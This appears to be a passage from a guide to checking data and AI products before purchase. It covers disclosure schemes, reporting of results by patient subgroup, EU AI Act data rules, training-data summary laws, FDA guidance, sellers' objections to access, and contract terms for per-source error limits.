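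Several groups have published standard questions for sellers to answer. The questions are a useful starting point, but most were not designed to reveal uneven quality.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes the best-known scheme. One question covers errors and noise in the dataset as a whole, and another covers the size of subgroups such as age groups, but none covers errors within each subgroup. The seller of dataset B could therefore truthfully report that about 2% of the labels are wrong and that the data comes from 40 sources of equal size, without revealing that one source is mostly wrong. Gebru and colleagues also state that a datasheet isn't meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains.

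*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM, comes closer with a form for finished AI services. The form includes a question about whether the supplier checked each dataset for bias and a suggestion to report differences in error rates between groups. But "Proprietary" is an acceptable answer, so a supplier can complete the form without revealing much.

A seller may answer honestly and still give a buyer little useful information, as a made-up example in the same paper shows. A fingerprint company tests its service on its own employees and other office workers in the building, and finds no systematic differences between groups. Elsewhere on the form, the company says the service works less well for people who have done manual labour. The test apparently included few of those people, if any. Arnold and colleagues recommend that suppliers shouldn't choose their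 own measures and test conditions, and the same should apply to the choice of groups.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the STANDING Together recommendations for health data, which do best on this point. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the 29 recommendations. Under them, dataset creators should report errors that affect some groups more than others, along with differences in missing data and in the uncertainty of measurements. Developers should report a model's performance for groups they identified in advance and look for unexpected groups on which it does badly.

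One recommendation covers how the labels were made, including any use of a proxy for what the developer wants to predict. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm that used past healthcare costs as a proxy for patients' need for care. It underestimated how ill Black patients were because the health system had historically spent too little on them. This problem could occur even if every cost was recorded accurately, so a check for recording errors would not catch it.

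Even these recommendations don't require a measured label error rate for each slice. They focus on groups of patients, so a buyer would have to ask separately for results by labeller and date. They are also voluntary unless a regulator, funder or buyer requires them.

### What published tests leave out

Published studies of radiology products usually don't report results by group, so a buyer who can't find these results in a seller's documents is unlikely to find them in the research either. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 products on the market.

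| What the study reported by sex, age or race | Studies | Share of all studies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients in each group | 392 | 72% |
| The product's results for each group | 83 | 15% |
| Both | 77 | 14% |

The 77 studies covered only 52 products, so a hospital considering any of the other 200 would have found no study with both kinds of information. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-funded studies were significantly more likely to report results by group.

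The search ended in November 2024, and one author carried out the review, so some studies may be missing. The gap is too large for missing studies to change the conclusion. Many studies already compare results between scanner manufacturers, so a buyer may find those more easily.

Walston and colleagues show how much an overall result can hide, using the same arithmetic as the e/p ceiling for wrong labels. Across several studies, a chest X-ray product called Lunit Insight CXR detected an average of 84% of cases, and women made up an average of 47% of the patients. If all the missed cases were in women, the detection rate for women would be

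1 − (1 − 0.84) / 0.47 ≈ 66%

For a group with 14% of the patients, it could be zero. This calculation is approximate because it should use the group's share of patients with the disease, which may differ from its share of all patients. It also gives only the worst possible result, which is not evidence that the product performs that badly for women.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and medicine. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, quotes the main rule on data quality. Training, validation and test data must be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose, and as complete and error-free as possible.

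Article 10, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data. Developers must examine the data for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or rights, or lead to discrimination. According to an explanatory passage, which the firm also reproduces, the quality requirement covers labels, and developers should consider the groups of people they intend the system to be used on.

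These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. Systems built into products that already have to meet EU safety laws have until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products.

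Article 10 gives a buyer a strong reason to ask about labels and bias now, since a system bought in 2026 may still be in use in 2028. But the article sets no maximum error rate, overall or for a slice. The seller of dataset B might argue that 98% accuracy is as close to error-free as possible, and the wording is unclear about whether one very bad source would break the rule.

It also doesn't give the buyer a right to inspect the data. Article 13 of the Act is more useful because it requires sellers to give users relevant information about the data and, where appropriate, the system's performance on specific groups of people. A buyer can ask for that information now and make it a condition of purchase. An outside organisation called a notified body checks some high-risk systems before sale, but the buyer may not see everything it examined.

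### Rules that require a summary of training data

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers must publish a summary of the training content using a standard template. This duty began for new models in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A similar California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their data, including its sources, how it was cleaned, and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material.

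These summaries can help a buyer decide what to test. For example, if most of a model's medical text came from web forums, the buyer might test its medical answers more thoroughly. But neither summary includes error rates for those sources, and 250 planted documents would not be noticeable in a description of billions of documents.

In their January 2026 paper, Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies that explain why rules like these often achieve less than lawmakers hope. The first is assuming that the required information is enough for its stated purpose. A description can show what a developer did to improve its data, but an auditor who wants to know how well the data represents a population needs a large random sample or the full dataset, and current rules often require neither.

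The second fallacy is to assume that the information will be accurate. Food labels in the United States offer a comparison. In random checks in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later stopped these checks. California's law has similar weaknesses because it names no enforcement agency and caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. The EU can impose far larger fines, but outsiders still can't verify most claims about training data just by using the model.

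Disclosure may not change how companies behave. A developer could comply by listing thousands of sources in no useful order, or by writing a phrase such as "publicly available online content". Customers also have little power if every competing model uses the same kinds of data.

A business or hospital, unlike someone reading a food label, can make payment depend on an inspection. This is more realistic for the buyer of a custom dataset than for one of millions of customers for the same language model.

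### Medical devices and government purchases in the United States

Walston and colleagues point out that FDA approval and the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU, show that a device works acceptably for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups of patients. Companies must submit evidence to get either one, but they don't have to publish it in a peer-reviewed journal.

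In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices include results for patient subgroups in their applications. Such guidance isn't binding, but a hospital can ask the manufacturer for the same analysis. If the manufacturer has already prepared it for the FDA, sharing it should take little extra work.

Federal agencies have separate guidance for buying AI. In December 2025, the White House budget office told them to obtain documents such as a model card or data card from sellers of large language models. A model card summarises how the developer built and tested a model, and a data card summarises what a dataset contains. These documents may mention known weaknesses, but an agency that wants error rates by source would have to ask for them separately. The guidance has changed often, so agencies should check for later changes.

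### Sellers' objections

Sellers have good reasons to limit access. The mix of sources and the rules for filtering them can be valuable trade secrets, and Cen and Alur note that more access makes the system easier for an auditor to copy. But for many checks, the buyer only needs to know which records share a source. The seller can label the sources 1 to 40 and keep their names private, although the buyer then can't use its own knowledge of which suppliers are unreliable.

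Privacy is a stronger objection for medical records. Removing names may not be enough to protect patients, but also removing the hospital, date and age could make a group of bad records impossible to find. It is often better to keep those details and let an auditor examine the records on the seller's computers and release only counts.

A new provision of EU law, *Article 4a* (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu), allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health data, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A seller subject to this rule can't say that EU law always forbids it from using such data to look for bias. But the exception is narrow and doesn't entitle the buyer to see the records.

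A seller's copyright licence may let it train on a collection of books but not give copies to anyone else. In that case, an inspection on the seller's premises or a query that returns counts could help. Neither method removes the legal risk if the seller used the books without permission. Shen and colleagues observe that full disclosure can invite lawsuits, so a developer may prefer the smaller penalty for disclosing too little.

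The cost of an audit depends mainly on how many records people have to relabel. If a radiologist needs five minutes per scan, checking 400 scans takes about 33 hours. That is a modest expense for a hospital system buying a major product, but perhaps not for a single clinic. Several clinics could share the cost of one audit if it included each clinic's types of scanner and patient.

An independent auditor can answer several of these objections, but an auditor from outside the company may still be hired by it. Cen and Alur call this an external auditor, and use "third-party auditor" for one the company didn't hire. Verma and colleagues write that companies rarely share the results of their internal audits, which outsiders don't consider very credible. The buyer should therefore help choose the auditor, decide which slices to check, and receive the results for every slice, including those that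 passed.

### What to put in the contract

A seller's answers to a questionnaire may be worth little if they turn out to be false and the contract doesn't mention them. Arnold and colleagues suggest using their fact sheets as a basis for service agreements. A contract that deals with uneven quality could include these terms:

- a maximum error rate for each source and important case type, as well as for the whole dataset
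- a written standard for what counts as an error, and a named person or organisation to settle disputes
- the buyer's right to choose the sample from a complete index
- a duty to keep each record's source, labeller, date and original label, and a list of the records filtered out
- notice before the seller changes its suppliers, labelling instructions, filters or model version
- a deadline for correcting or replacing any source that fails, followed by a check on a new sample.

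Dataset B would pass a 2% limit on the average error rate but fail an added 10% limit for each source, which would still allow some ordinary mistakes. The buyer shouldn't set the limit for each source much lower than it can check, because confirming a very low error rate requires checking hundreds of records per source.

The contract should also let the buyer decide what happens to a source that fails. Deleting the bad source from dataset B would leave only correct labels, but if that source had the only scans of young children, the model would have none to learn from. The buyer might then need the seller to relabel the scans instead.
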